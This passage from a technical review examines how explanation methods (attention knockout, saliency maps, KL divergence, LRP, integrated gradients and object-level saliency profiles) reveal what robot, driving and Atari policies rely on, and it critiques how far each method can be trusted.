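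Using the same attention method across architectures does not make the results fully comparable. Yu and colleagues applied their method to policies built on three kinds of pretrained network and added up the attention to each type of input. The largest share went to the image in one policy, the text in another and the action tokens in the third. The networks feed these inputs to the action expert in different ways, so the shares partly reflect each network's wiring. Yu and colleagues say only that their maps "describe where attention goes". Chen and colleagues go further and take maps from four example episodes as confirmation that their training aligned the policy's "internal visual cognition" with its actions. Establishing that alignment would require an intervention.

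*FocusVLA* (Xu, Yu and Li, 2026) did combine attention with an intervention. It measured how π0.5 divides its attention between a camera showing the whole scene and the robot's wrist cameras. The wrist views usually received more, and in failed attempts the imbalance was larger and changed less over time. The measure adds the wrist cameras together, so on a robot with two wrist cameras and one scene camera, even attention would give the wrists two thirds.

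Xu and colleagues, citing Jain and Wallace, note that such ratios do not necessarily show what a policy relies on. They therefore hid one view at a time while the robot planned its movements in a block-stacking task. Success fell from 85% to 65% without the scene view and to 20% without the wrist view. Each condition had only 20 attempts, so the drop of four successes without the scene view could be chance, but the drop of 13 without the wrist view is unlikely to be. In this case, the intervention supports the interpretation based on attention ratios.

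### Cutting attention inside a VLA

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, compared attention maps and interventions in more detail, mainly on π0.5 and OpenVLA. Their main intervention is attention knockout. Before the softmax, they add a mask M to the scores that compare queries with keys:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. M is 0 where attention is allowed and −∞ where it is blocked. A blocked token gets a weight of exactly zero, and the softmax redistributes the weight it would have had among the other tokens, in proportion to their weights. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first changes the others to 0.6 and 0.4.

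Shi and colleagues made cuts during prefill, when the model processes the images and the instruction, and during generation, when the action tokens read the result. The table shows success rates over 200 episodes in each of LIBERO's four task groups, with the cut applied in every layer. LIBERO-10 contains the longest tasks.

| Model | Cut | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
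| π0.5 | None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5 | Between images and text, in prefill | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| π0.5 | From actions to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5 | From actions to images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA | To images, in prefill | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | From actions to text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
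| OpenVLA | From actions to images | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 depends mainly on a path from images to actions, which limits the role of language, while OpenVLA needs both images and text. The Goal results suggest, more narrowly, that π0.5 depends little on a direct path from text to actions. All ten Goal tasks use the same scene, so the policy needs the instruction to know what to do. Yet π0.5 succeeds 96.5% of the time when its actions cannot attend to any text. It fails when the images and text cannot exchange information earlier, even though its actions can still attend to the instruction. The image tokens must therefore be carrying the instruction. A map showing no attention from actions to words would wrongly suggest that π0.5 ignores its instructions.

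In OpenVLA, information moves the other way, from image to text. The image tokens come first and cannot attend to the text, but the text tokens can attend to the image. This would explain why OpenVLA still completes 44% of the Spatial tasks when its actions cannot attend to the image. Blocking the text therefore also removes visual information, so the zeros in that row do not measure how much OpenVLA relies on language alone.

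A policy can depend on some text tokens that have no meaning. On LIBERO-10, blocking only the instruction lowered π0.5's success rate by 7.5 percentage points, while blocking only the start marker and the line break after the instruction lowered it by 36. Most of π0.5's apparent dependence on text in these tasks therefore involves formatting. For OpenVLA, the researchers blocked the instruction together with the fixed question around it, so they cannot tell which of the two the model depends on.

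A cut can also do harm by leaving the network with misleading information. On LIBERO-10, separating images from text in prefill reduced π0.5's success rate to 0%. Also stopping the actions from attending to the text raised it to 71.5%, probably because text tokens that have never combined with the image are unfamiliar to the action expert. The second cut did not help in the other three groups.

With both cuts in place, the instruction has no direct path to the actions. The 71.5% success rate therefore suggests that π0.5 can often infer the LIBERO-10 task from the scene alone. In LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't indicate the task, success was 10.5%, about what a policy would get by always performing the same one of the ten tasks.

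Shi and colleagues also blocked attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time, because residual connections can carry information past a single blocked layer. In π0.5, blocking attention to images only around the most sensitive layer reduced success on LIBERO-10 to 4%. This means that much of the visual information passes through a narrow range of layers. OpenVLA had several such ranges, a difference that an average over all layers would hide.

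### Where the maps and the interventions disagree

To measure where the attention goes, Shi and colleagues average the weights from the action tokens to each image patch. The simulator supplies the exact outline M of the robot and the objects that matter to the task. Three measures compare the resulting map with this outline:

- Mass is the share of all attention that falls inside M.
- IoU₉₀ takes the 10% of patches with the most attention, H, and divides their overlap with M by the area that the two cover together: |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|.
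- Hit is the share of steps in which the single patch with the most attention lies inside M.

| Measure on LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, robot and objects | 0.588 | 0.633 |
| IoU₉₀, objects only | 0.150 | 0.138 |
| IoU₉₀, robot and objects | 0.197 | 0.223 |
| Hit, robot and objects | 0.960 | 0.635 |

The researchers infer from the higher IoU₉₀ for robot and objects that attention covers the whole area of interaction, not just the objects. But a larger outline has a higher IoU₉₀ by chance. If the top 10% of patches were scattered at random, the score would be about 0.03 for an outline covering 5% of the image and 0.08 for one covering 30%. Without such a baseline, the measures can't show that attention favours a region.

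The attention measures also do not show how much a policy depends on what it attends to. The image patch that OpenVLA attends to most lies on the robot or an object 96% of the time, compared with 63% for π0.5. When attention from actions to images is blocked, both models fail almost completely on LIBERO-10, but in the other three LIBERO task groups OpenVLA keeps some of its success and π0.5 keeps almost none. So OpenVLA, whose top patch is more often on something relevant, depends less on that attention, if anything. The measures also cannot detect what information the image tokens contain. Attention to a patch on the moka pot counts as attention to the pot, even if the policy is using that patch's token to get information about the instruction.

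The maps and the interventions agree better on how important the objects are. In tasks with two parts, such as turning on a stove and then putting a moka pot on it, attention moves from the first object to the second. Painting the target object in the background colour lowered success by an average of 76 percentage points for π0.5 and 48 for OpenVLA. As in Atari, the size of the effect depends on how the pixels are hidden. Painting over the gripper in the background colour reduced π0.5's success by 53 points, but painting it black reduced it by only 7, probably because a black shape still shows where the gripper is.

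Hiding the whole robot in the background colour lowered OpenVLA's score by 69 points, but it lowered the score of OpenVLA-OFT, a version fine-tuned to output continuous actions directly, by only 18. A finding about one vision-language-action model may therefore not hold even for a closely related one.

Finally, Shi and colleagues changed the instruction but not the scene. Success fell from 75% to 30% when they replaced "moka pot" with "frypan", but rose from 75% to 100% when they replaced "white mug" with "red mug". They interpret the high scores after some edits as a sign that the policy often carries on with the original task. This fits the 71.5% success on LIBERO-10 without a direct path for the instruction. A map of attention to the image shows neither result.

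Knockout can show that a policy needs a path under one particular cut, but not that the path is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest testing sufficiency by copying internal activity from one run into another, but they leave this to future work.

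## What changes when actions are continuous and inputs are not images?

When a robot's policy outputs continuous actions and takes inputs other than images, there are no logits to compare or pixels to blur. Researchers who want to explain the policy therefore have to choose how to measure a change in its action and how to remove an input.

### What a continuous policy outputs

Like the continuous Pong agent, many robot policies output a bell curve for each dimension of the action, such as each joint. The curve for dimension i has a mean μ_i and a spread σ_i (its standard deviation). In some of these policies, the mean depends on the observation but the spread is fixed. Other policies, such as those trained with TD3, a common algorithm for continuous control, output a single action vector with no spread.

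Like π0.5, many recent VLAs output a chunk, which is a sequence of future actions. Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, describe each denoising step with one formula, where Z₀ holds the random starting numbers:

Z_{t+1} = f(Z_t, C, t)

The context C comes from the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state. Different starting numbers can lead to different chunks for the same image, so a researcher who compares actions before and after a perturbation should start both runs from the same numbers.

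The network's output is often processed further before it produces a movement. The legged robot in *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) clips, scales and offsets each output to get a target angle, and a simple controller then drives the joint towards that angle. Clipping can stop a change in the output from affecting the action, just as the softmax does when all logits rise by the same amount. If the limit is 1 and a perturbation raises an output from 1.2 to 1.5, a score based on the unclipped output counts the change, but the target angle stays the same.

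### No short list of alternatives

In Pong, an explanation of why the agent moved up can compare that action with the five others. SARFA, VisionMask and the Action Q-Transformer all depend on a finite list of actions. A robot with 12 joints could have moved each joint slightly more or less, in any combination, so someone has to choose which alternative to compare with what it did.

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, search for one. Starting from the same state, they look for a sequence of actions a′ that earns more reward than the original sequence a but stays close to it. Their distance is

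D = Σ |a_t − a′_t| / (|a_t| + δ)

where the small number δ prevents division by zero. A second policy, which they train with a version of TD3, maximises the reward minus a multiple of D. In an example about insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, the original doses earned a reward of 12.8 over an hour. The closest of three alternatives earned 13.7, at a distance of 1.13.

A doctor can learn from this search which doses would have worked better, but not why the original policy chose the worse ones, because the search uses only that policy's recorded actions, not its network.

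### Which joint changed more?

To adapt the score of Greydanus and colleagues, one can replace the logits with the mean actions and measure the squared distance between them. Another option is the KL divergence between the action distributions before and after the perturbation. The two can disagree about what changed. Suppose that hiding one input shifts the mean actions of two joints and leaves their spreads alone:

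| | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the mean | 0.10 | 0.02 | |
| Spread | 0.5 | 0.05 | |
| Squared distance | 0.0100 | 0.0004 | Joint 1, 96% |
| KL divergence | 0.02 | 0.08 | Joint 2, 80% |

The squared distances are 0.10² and 0.02², and 0.0100 / 0.0104 is 96%. For the KL divergence, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the formula for one dimension. With μ and σ before the perturbation and μ′ and σ′ after it,

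D_i = ln(σ_i / σ′_i) + (σ′_i² + (μ′_i − μ_i)²) / (2σ_i²) − ½

If the spread stays the same, the logarithm is zero and σ_i² / (2σ_i²) cancels the ½. This leaves (μ′_i − μ_i)² / (2σ_i²), a squared difference weighted by the spread, as *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) also derives. Joint 1 contributes 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and joint 2 contributes 0.0004 / 0.005 = 0.08. If the joints' distributions are independent, the contributions add up to 0.10.

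Squared distance weights one unit of action equally for every joint. That may be reasonable if both joints use radians, but the result depends on the units. Expressing only joint 2 in degrees changes its shift to 1.15 degrees and raises its share to 99%, although the robot moves as before. The KL divergence doesn't change, because the spread grows by the same factor as the shift.

Using the KL divergence instead assumes that changes should be measured relative to the policy's spread. Joint 2 moved by 40% of its spread and joint 1 by only 20%. A narrow spread may mean that the joint needs precise control, but it may also result from training settings that encourage or discourage exploration. If the deployed robot always uses the mean action, the spread doesn't affect its movements.

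The KL divergence also increases when only the spread changes. If joint 2's spread doubles to 0.10 and neither mean shifts, the divergence is 0.81, eight times the total in the example, while the squared distance between the means is zero.

KL divergence can't be used for a deterministic policy, because the formula would divide by a spread of zero. *SHIRO* (2022) avoids this by treating the noise added during training as the spread, but the result then depends on a noise setting that the researchers chose. For policies that produce chunks of actions, repeated denoising makes even the gradient of an action's log-probability hard to compute, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026).

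The relative distance used by Dong and colleagues also depends on the size of the original action. If the two joints' original actions were 0.5 and 0.04, joint 2 would account for 71% of the change. If they were 0.1 and 0.5, joint 1 would account for 96%. None of these measures is evidence of which shift matters for the task. A knee that is off by 0.02 as the foot lands might make the robot fall, but a researcher can find that out only by letting the robot continue.

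### An early test on a driving policy

The mask network that Shi and colleagues published in 2020 used squared distance. They tested it on Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the policy receives a camera image and outputs two numbers, for forward speed and steering. The mask m(s) gives every pixel of the image s a number between 0 and 1, and training minimises

L = Σ ½‖π(m(s) ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α‖m(s)‖₁

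A larger α favours a smaller mask. The formula doesn't require a list of actions, but it gives equal weight to equal changes in speed and steering because both outputs use normalised units.

Shi and colleagues trained the driving policy on one map, recorded 50,000 of its observations and actions, and trained the mask on them. The masks mostly kept the white line at the edge of the road and the dashed yellow line in the middle. When the researchers raised α, the masks narrowed to the inner sides of the lines and the parts closest to the car.

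They then let the policy drive on ten maps with only the masked image. On nine of them it earned more reward than with the full image, which they took as evidence that the mask keeps only what matters. But if removing the background improves the driving, the background must have been influencing the original policy. The mask therefore shows what is enough for good driving but leaves out something that was making the original policy drive worse.

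Shi and colleagues also marked the two lines by hand and measured how much of them each mask kept and how much background it removed. The product of the two measures accounted for 50% to 76% of the variance in reward across four maps. However, all the masks belonged to the same driving policy and differed only in α. The correlation shows that the policy drives worse with a worse mask, but does little to explain why one policy drives better than another.

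A more direct comparison covered policies trained with PPO, SAC and TD3. The masks for the SAC and TD3 policies kept nearly all of the lines but also much of the background, and these policies drove less steadily than the PPO policy. The PPO policy once failed at an unfamiliar left turn beside grass and a lake, where the mask moved from the edge line to the scenery and the car got stuck. The researchers blamed this "attention shift" for the failure, but they didn't test that explanation by editing the scenery.

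More recent work on continuous control from images often uses saliency maps to train or illustrate an agent, without testing the maps as explanations. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores the maps of several agents on five simulated control tasks with distracting video backgrounds. The paper's own agent reached an AUC of 0.908, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the next best reached 0.862. The score measures how well a map agrees with the regions relevant to the task, so, like a comparison with human gaze, it cannot establish that the map shows what the policy relies on. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) compares maps of robot manipulation policies by eye.

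*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes saliency maps from the gradient of a value function, so the maps show which pixels affect the predicted reward, but not necessarily which ones affect the action.

### Measuring relevance from a reference

Methods that divide an output among the inputs, such as LRP, also need a reference value from which to measure that output. For a classifier, the natural reference is f(x) = 0, where its decision changes from "cat" to "not a cat". A real-valued output has no such boundary, so Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that the person asking for an explanation should specify the reference value.

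They give the example of an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900, so the item sells for 1,100. If the price is measured from zero, the bidders share responsibility for it about equally, since either bid would have raised it well above zero. If the seller would not have accepted less than 1,000, it is more useful to explain the 100 above that minimum, and the first bidder is responsible for all of it.

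The same applies to a robot. Suppose a policy sets a knee to 0.9 radians when it is usually at 0.8. If we measure the angle from zero, the explanation is mostly about why the knee is bent at all. An engineer probably wants to know why it is bending more than usual, which we can explain by measuring from 0.8 instead.

Subtracting the reference from the output doesn't give LRP this focus, because it changes only a constant in the last layer and LRP doesn't explain constants. Letzgus and colleagues instead rewrite the last layers. In the auction, a network can compute the higher bid as half the sum of the bids plus half their difference, or 1,000 + 100. Their method caps every activation in the last hidden layer at the same level, chosen so that the remaining output is the 100 above the reference. The sum and the difference then contribute 50 each, so the general price level no longer outweighs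 the difference between the bidders. But every output needs its own rewriting, so a robot with many joints needs many of them.

Beylier and colleagues used zero as the reference because it already had a meaning in their task. Their policy controls a simulated arm with 26 muscles and outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each. A positive number increases the muscle's activation, a negative one decreases it, and zero leaves it unchanged. This reference suits questions about why the arm starts or stops moving. But when a muscle stays highly activated to hold the arm still, the policy's output for it is zero, so there is no relevance to distribute, even though the policy may depend on several inputs to keep the arm there.

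They also had to change the LRP rule. For Atari and their custom Pong games, they used a version called the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0:

R_{i←k} = R_k · [α · (a_i w_ik)⁺ / Σ_h (a_h w_hk)⁺ − β · (a_i w_ik)⁻ / Σ_h (a_h w_hk)⁻]

The plus signs keep only positive contributions, and the minus signs keep only negative ones. With β = 0, inputs that lower a neuron's activation get no relevance. Beylier and colleagues chose this setting for their Atari networks because the pixel values and activations are never negative. The arm's joint readings and its network's activations can be negative, so they used α = 2 and β = 1 for the arm.

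The two settings can give different results. If a neuron has relevance 1 and its inputs contribute 3 and −1, the Atari setting assigns the inputs 1 and 0, while the arm setting assigns them 2 and −1. The second input would still get −1 if it contributed only −0.01, because it is the only negative contribution. A difference between an Atari profile and an arm profile may therefore come partly from the settings. Comparisons between two arm policies avoid this problem.

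The check with other methods was also weaker for the arm. Because training took several days, Beylier and colleagues repeated only one comparison, and only with gradient maps. Policies trained with moving buttons again gave the buttons more weight on average than policies trained with fixed ones, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

### Inputs with no neutral value

Blurring can hide part of an image by blending it into the neighbouring pixels, but a joint angle has none to blend into. Researchers often replace such an input with zero, but zero is also a valid reading. In Cart Pole, for example, a pole angle of zero means the pole is upright. The policy in *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* receives each joint angle as an offset from the robot's default pose, so setting one to zero gives the policy the false information that the joint is in that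 pose.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, used zero as the baseline for a simulated four-legged robot. Its policy receives 64 numbers of nine types, such as joint positions, joint torques and foot contact. For each input i, they computed integrated gradients in 25 steps and added up the sizes over all outputs j:

G_i = Σ_j |x_i · (average of ∂F_j/∂x_i on the way from zero to x)|

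Taking absolute values prevents an increase in one joint's output from cancelling a decrease in another's. However, the path starts from an impossible state, because one of the inputs is the direction of gravity, a vector of length 1, and at the baseline its length is 0. When the robot stands level, the sideways components of gravity are also zero, so the factor x_i makes their scores zero however strongly the policy would react to a tilt.

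Joint positions, the gravity vector, and the body's linear and angular velocity together accounted for about 80% of the importance in three skills (getting up after a fall, trotting and bounding). The ranking partly depends on how the researchers grouped the inputs, because they averaged the scores within each group. If 12 joint inputs scored 1 each and three gravity inputs scored 2 each, gravity would rank first by average, but the joints would by total.

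The ranking also left out a clock signal that keeps the gait in rhythm. When Yu and colleagues included it, the clock accounted for 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any type of sensor reading.

The researchers tested the ranking by training new policies. Policies given only the four top-ranked input types performed 94% to 99% as well as those given all nine. With only the other five types, the robot trotted at 12% of its usual speed and bounded at 6%. For getting up, one policy with only these low-ranked inputs did about as well as the others, though far fewer training runs succeeded. The policies with four types started training from carefully chosen poses, while those with all nine started from random ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inputs. Training a new policy also shows only which inputs are enough to learn a skill, and the original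 policy may have relied on different ones.

This distinction matters because sensors often duplicate each other. In *Blind Dexterity* (2026), a humanoid robot trained without readings of its tilt and rotation still kept its balance and recovered from pushes, though less reliably. A policy that also lacked its previous commands failed to recover in simulation. Comparing the commanded joint positions with the actual ones probably reveals how the body is being pushed. If a policy receives all of these inputs, replacing only the tilt reading may have little effect, just as hiding only the ball in Pong may have little effect.

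The effects of position and velocity are hard to separate when a policy receives positions from several moments. Suppose a policy gets a joint's angle every 0.02 seconds and a researcher adds 0.05 radians to only the latest reading. The joint now seems to have gained 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5 radians per second. The policy may react to this false change in velocity, but the saliency map will attribute the reaction to the joint's position. Shifting all the recent readings by the same amount would change the position without changing the velocity. The same false change in velocity occurs when an Atari agent receives four frames at once and a method moves the ball in only one of them.

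Yu and colleagues gave one policy the readings from the two previous steps along with the current ones, and found the current readings more important. But that policy already received velocities as separate inputs, so comparing positions over time was less necessary. Beylier and colleagues also used separate inputs for velocity and acceleration, which let them observe that relevance moved from accelerations to velocities during training. A map of positions alone could not have shown this.

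One can substitute a value from another situation instead of zero. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) studies policies for legged robots that imitate a reference motion. Two encoders summarise the motion, one by splitting it into waves of different frequencies and the other in a form it learns freely. To measure how much a policy relies on an encoder, the researchers ran 1,000 simulated robots in parallel and shuffled that encoder's output among them at every step. Each robot then received realistic values from a different robot's motion.

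The researchers shuffled each encoder separately and both together, then averaged each encoder's effect with the other intact and with the other shuffled. The humanoid relied mainly on the freely learned encoder and the four-legged robot on the wave encoder. In a further experiment that supported this result, giving the wave encoder more detailed information substantially improved the four-legged robot's tracking but hardly affected the humanoid's. Shuffling still has a weakness, because a value that is realistic on its own can be impossible in combination with the robot's other readings.

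### Explaining a chunk of actions

Agrawal and colleagues deal with continuous outputs and mixed inputs at the same time. They tested their method on Evo-1, a VLA that receives camera images, an instruction and eight numbers describing the robot's state. To get a single quantity to explain, they square all the outputs of the action network and add them up over the denoising steps:

φ = Σ_t ‖f(Z_t, C, t)‖²

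One backward pass then gives the gradient of φ for all steps at once. The method combines this gradient with the attention weights to score image patches and words. For the robot's state, it multiplies each reading by its gradient, drops negative results, and scales the rest by the relevance of the state as a whole.

The formula has a built-in reference of zero for both outputs and inputs. Since the gradient of f² is 2f · ∂f, an output of 0.5 counts five times as much as an output of 0.1 with the same sensitivity. Outputs near zero hardly count, so the map may miss the inputs that keep them there. A state reading of exactly zero gets no relevance, because the formula multiplies by the reading. The method also treats the noisy actions at each step as fixed, so it ignores any effect an input has on later steps through the results of earlier ones.

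The researchers tested the maps by masking or keeping the highest-ranked regions and measuring how far the actions changed. They also let the robot keep acting on altered input and chose new regions for each chunk of actions. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues for this second kind of test because altering an input can affect the states and actions that follow.

On Meta-World's robot tasks, the method identified important regions better than averaged attention weights did, but the difference disappeared once enough of the image was masked or restored. On LIBERO, the method clearly beat random regions of the same size, but beat averaged attention weights only when more than half of the image patches remained.

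## Do findings carry over between tasks, rewards and training algorithms?

A saliency map describes one network's response to one frame. To check whether a finding about one agent also holds for another, researchers must convert the maps into comparable numbers. Beylier and colleagues did this in work first posted in 2025 and published in revised form in 2026. They applied the same procedure to Atari games, a custom version of Pong and a simulated arm, but what the agents relied on changed with the algorithm, the reward and the task.

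### Earlier measurements in Atari

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to follow a DQN as it learned Breakout. They saved a copy of the network after each of 200 training epochs and showed every copy the same 500 frames, taken from a game that the fully trained network had played. For each object they computed the relative relevance

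r = (relevance on the object / relevance in the whole frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

If r is 1, an object's pixels get as much relevance as the average pixel. Over six training runs, r rose first for the ball and a few epochs later for the paddle. After about 40 epochs the agents began to dig tunnels through the sides of the wall, and r rose for the cleared columns of bricks until about epoch 80.

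This sequence did not hold for every network. In one with fewer convolutional layers, relevance reached the ball and paddle about five epochs later but ended up higher on the tunnel. In a network with a single fully connected layer, relevance reached the ball and paddle early but was never high on the tunnel, and the network missed about one ball in four. The saliency method mattered too, since gradient maps of the original networks did not mark the tunnel at all. The researchers interpreted relevance on the tunnel as a sign of strategy, which Atrey and colleagues later challenged by moving the tunnel.

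In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared blur-based saliency maps with human gaze in six Atari games. To make the comparison on frames no person had played, they trained a separate network to predict where expert players look. The average correlation between the two kinds of map rose from 0.170 for untrained PPO agents to 0.320 after training. The untrained figure is above zero because even random networks react to bright spots.

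During training, this similarity to human gaze correlated with the game score, at 0.813 on average. But any two quantities that grow during training will correlate, even if neither depends on the other. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing trained agents from six other algorithms. Across these agents, the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.631 over five games.

They also changed the discount factor γ and left the rest of the algorithm alone. With γ = 0.9, a reward a hundred steps away counts for almost nothing, and the Breakout agent's saliency centred on the ball. With γ = 0.9999, the same reward keeps 99% of its value, and the saliency moved to the display of remaining lives. So a single setting can change what an agent relies on, even in the same game.

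The reasons for failure also seemed to differ between games. Just before agents lost a life in Montezuma's Revenge, their maps were less like human gaze than usual, and in one example the map did not highlight an approaching enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze than usual before a loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents overlook important objects in Montezuma's Revenge and choose bad actions in the other two games. They present these interpretations as hypotheses to test, as Atrey and colleagues recommend.

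### Adding up saliency by object

Beylier and colleagues reduce an agent's maps to a profile with one number per object. Let X be a set of frames, P_g(x) the pixels that belong to object g in frame x, and S_p(x) the saliency of pixel p, made positive and scaled so that maps are comparable. Then

h(g) = (1/|X|) · Σ_{x∈X} Σ_{p∈P_g(x)} S_p(x)

If the ball gets 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 of the saliency in three frames, its entry in the profile is 0.3. The formula works with any saliency map, but the main version uses LRP in two passes. The first finds the neurons in the last hidden layer that carry most of the output's relevance, and the second traces each of those neurons back to the input. An "object" can also be a whole sense, such as all the readings of joint angles and forces, so the profile is not limited to images.

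The rest of the procedure is meant to stop people from reading stories into the maps. It has five parts:

- Every profile averages over many frames, usually 50, so nobody picks a striking example.
- The researchers compute profiles throughout training, not only at the end.
- They compare groups of agents trained under controlled conditions.
- They pair differences between profiles with a measurement of behaviour.
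- They repeat the main comparisons with plain gradients, smoothed gradients and blurring.

Unlike the relative relevance measure of Lapuschkin and colleagues, the profile does not divide an object's saliency by its area, so it favors large objects. Suppose the bricks in Breakout cover 12% of the frame and get 60% of the saliency, while the ball covers 0.1% and gets 10%. The bricks then score six times as high as the ball in the profile, but their relative relevance is only 5, compared with 100 for the ball. Beylier and colleagues saw this effect in their custom Pong, where doubling the size of the ball raised its share of the saliency even in untrained networks. Comparing the same object across agents is therefore safer than comparing two objects within one agent.

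### Four algorithms in four games

In the first case study, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods, while QR-DQN is a version of DQN that estimates a range of possible future rewards instead of only the average. The networks were identical up to the output layer.

To test whether the profiles depended on the algorithm, the researchers measured the distance between each pair of agents' profiles, ranked the distances and used the ranks to calculate a statistic, R. R is 0 if agents trained with the same algorithm are no more alike than agents trained with different ones, and 1 if every same-algorithm pair is more alike than any different-algorithm pair. R was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The p-value was 0.01 in each game, the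 lowest possible with the 99 random reshufflings they used.

In Breakout, saliency for all four algorithms (DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO) moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle before the agents' scores improved. Later, the bricks' share of saliency climbed back to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO. Skill does not explain the difference, because QR-DQN scored about as high as A2C and PPO, roughly 400 points, while DQN levelled off at about 200.

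The researchers then recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

Δr = (r_new − r_old) / r_old

Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, meaning that the agents lost nearly all their reward, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. A control that recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks changed a similar number of pixels but affected none of the algorithms. This rules out the possibility that DQN agents fail whenever enough of the screen looks different.

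It is less clear how far this result extends to other colours. Standard Atari preprocessing converts frames to greyscale, so the network receives a new colour only as a new brightness. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) trained 247 agents to point at or track a target with a simulated arm, each with a different combination of brightness levels. The agents performed better with new levels that kept the order they had learned, such as a target darker than its background. Agents trained with a black target on a black background did best in training and worst after even small changes. Recolouring a brick might therefore do less harm if it stays brighter than its surroundings.

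### Why the algorithms differ

Beylier and colleagues suspected the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from repeatedly, whereas A2C and PPO learn only from recent play. Reusing old experience could give rare but rewarding arrangements of bricks more influence. The researchers trained three agents at each buffer size, from 100 to a million steps. The bricks' share of saliency rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones, and DQN agents with small buffers withstood the recolouring better. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Lapuschkin and colleagues found something similar in 2019. Their DQN with the largest memory discovered the tunnel later but ended up with the most relevance on it.

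Another study points to the learning objective instead. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained DQN and PPO to navigate a maze and compared their networks' activity at different positions. The DQN network had similar activity at positions with equivalent roles in the maze, such as mirror-image squares equally far from the goal, while the PPO network had similar activity wherever the best move was the same. To separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, the researchers also trained SARSA(n), which estimates values as DQN does but learns only from current play, as PPO does, and found that its network resembled DQN's.

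The same could be true in Breakout. The value of a position depends on the remaining bricks, because they are the points still to be won, whereas the best move for the paddle depends mostly on the ball. A DQN outputs value estimates, so an explanation of its output should include the bricks for that reason alone. But the objective can't be the only cause, because the buffer changed the bricks' share of the saliency within DQN. The two studies also measured different things, one the similarity of hidden activity in a maze and the other saliency in Breakout, so both factors may contribute.

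The discount factor also differed, at 0.98 for PPO and 0.99 for the other algorithms, as did the learning rates. Beylier and colleagues define an algorithm as the learning rule together with its usual settings. The values of R therefore show that these four combinations produce different profiles, not that every DQN will rely on the bricks.

### Changing the reward in Pong

For the second case study, Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong, two of them with a second ball.

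| Version | First ball | Second ball |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1 if the opponent misses, −1 if the agent does | None |
| Distractor | As in the baseline | No reward, bounces off both paddles |
| Dual | As in the baseline | +1 if the agent hits it, −1 if it misses, passes through the opponent's paddle |

The researchers trained 50 A2C agents on each version. In the distractor version, most of the saliency on the balls went to the first ball, and in the dual version it went to the second. This makes sense, because hitting the second ball earns a reward immediately, while hitting the first earns one only if the opponent later misses. The profiles of the two groups hardly overlapped (R = 0.97). The researchers attribute the difference to the reward, but the second ball also moves differently in the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward.

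They then gave 20 agents per version 100 trials in which the agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with more saliency, but someone who knew the reward could have predicted most of these choices without a saliency map. The more useful result is that distractor agents kept some saliency on the worthless second ball and sometimes still went after it, which no one would expect from the reward alone.

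The researchers also trained agents with the balls' colours swapped and found the same pattern, but this control is weak. One ball is light grey and the other yellow, and the usual conversion to greyscale gives them similar brightness, about 236 and 226 out of 255, so the swap barely changed the frames the agents received.

### Changing the reward in a driving simulator

Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, asked the same question about attention weights in a driving policy. The policy's encoder receives 280 tokens that describe the car, other road users, road geometry, traffic lights and the planned route. The researchers compared three agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards, and averaged the weights of the first attention layer.

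| Reward | Weight on the route | Weight on road geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights | 7.1% | 63.2% |
| The same, plus rewards for following the route | 33.5% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus terms for safe distance, speed and comfort | 16.4% | 52.1% |

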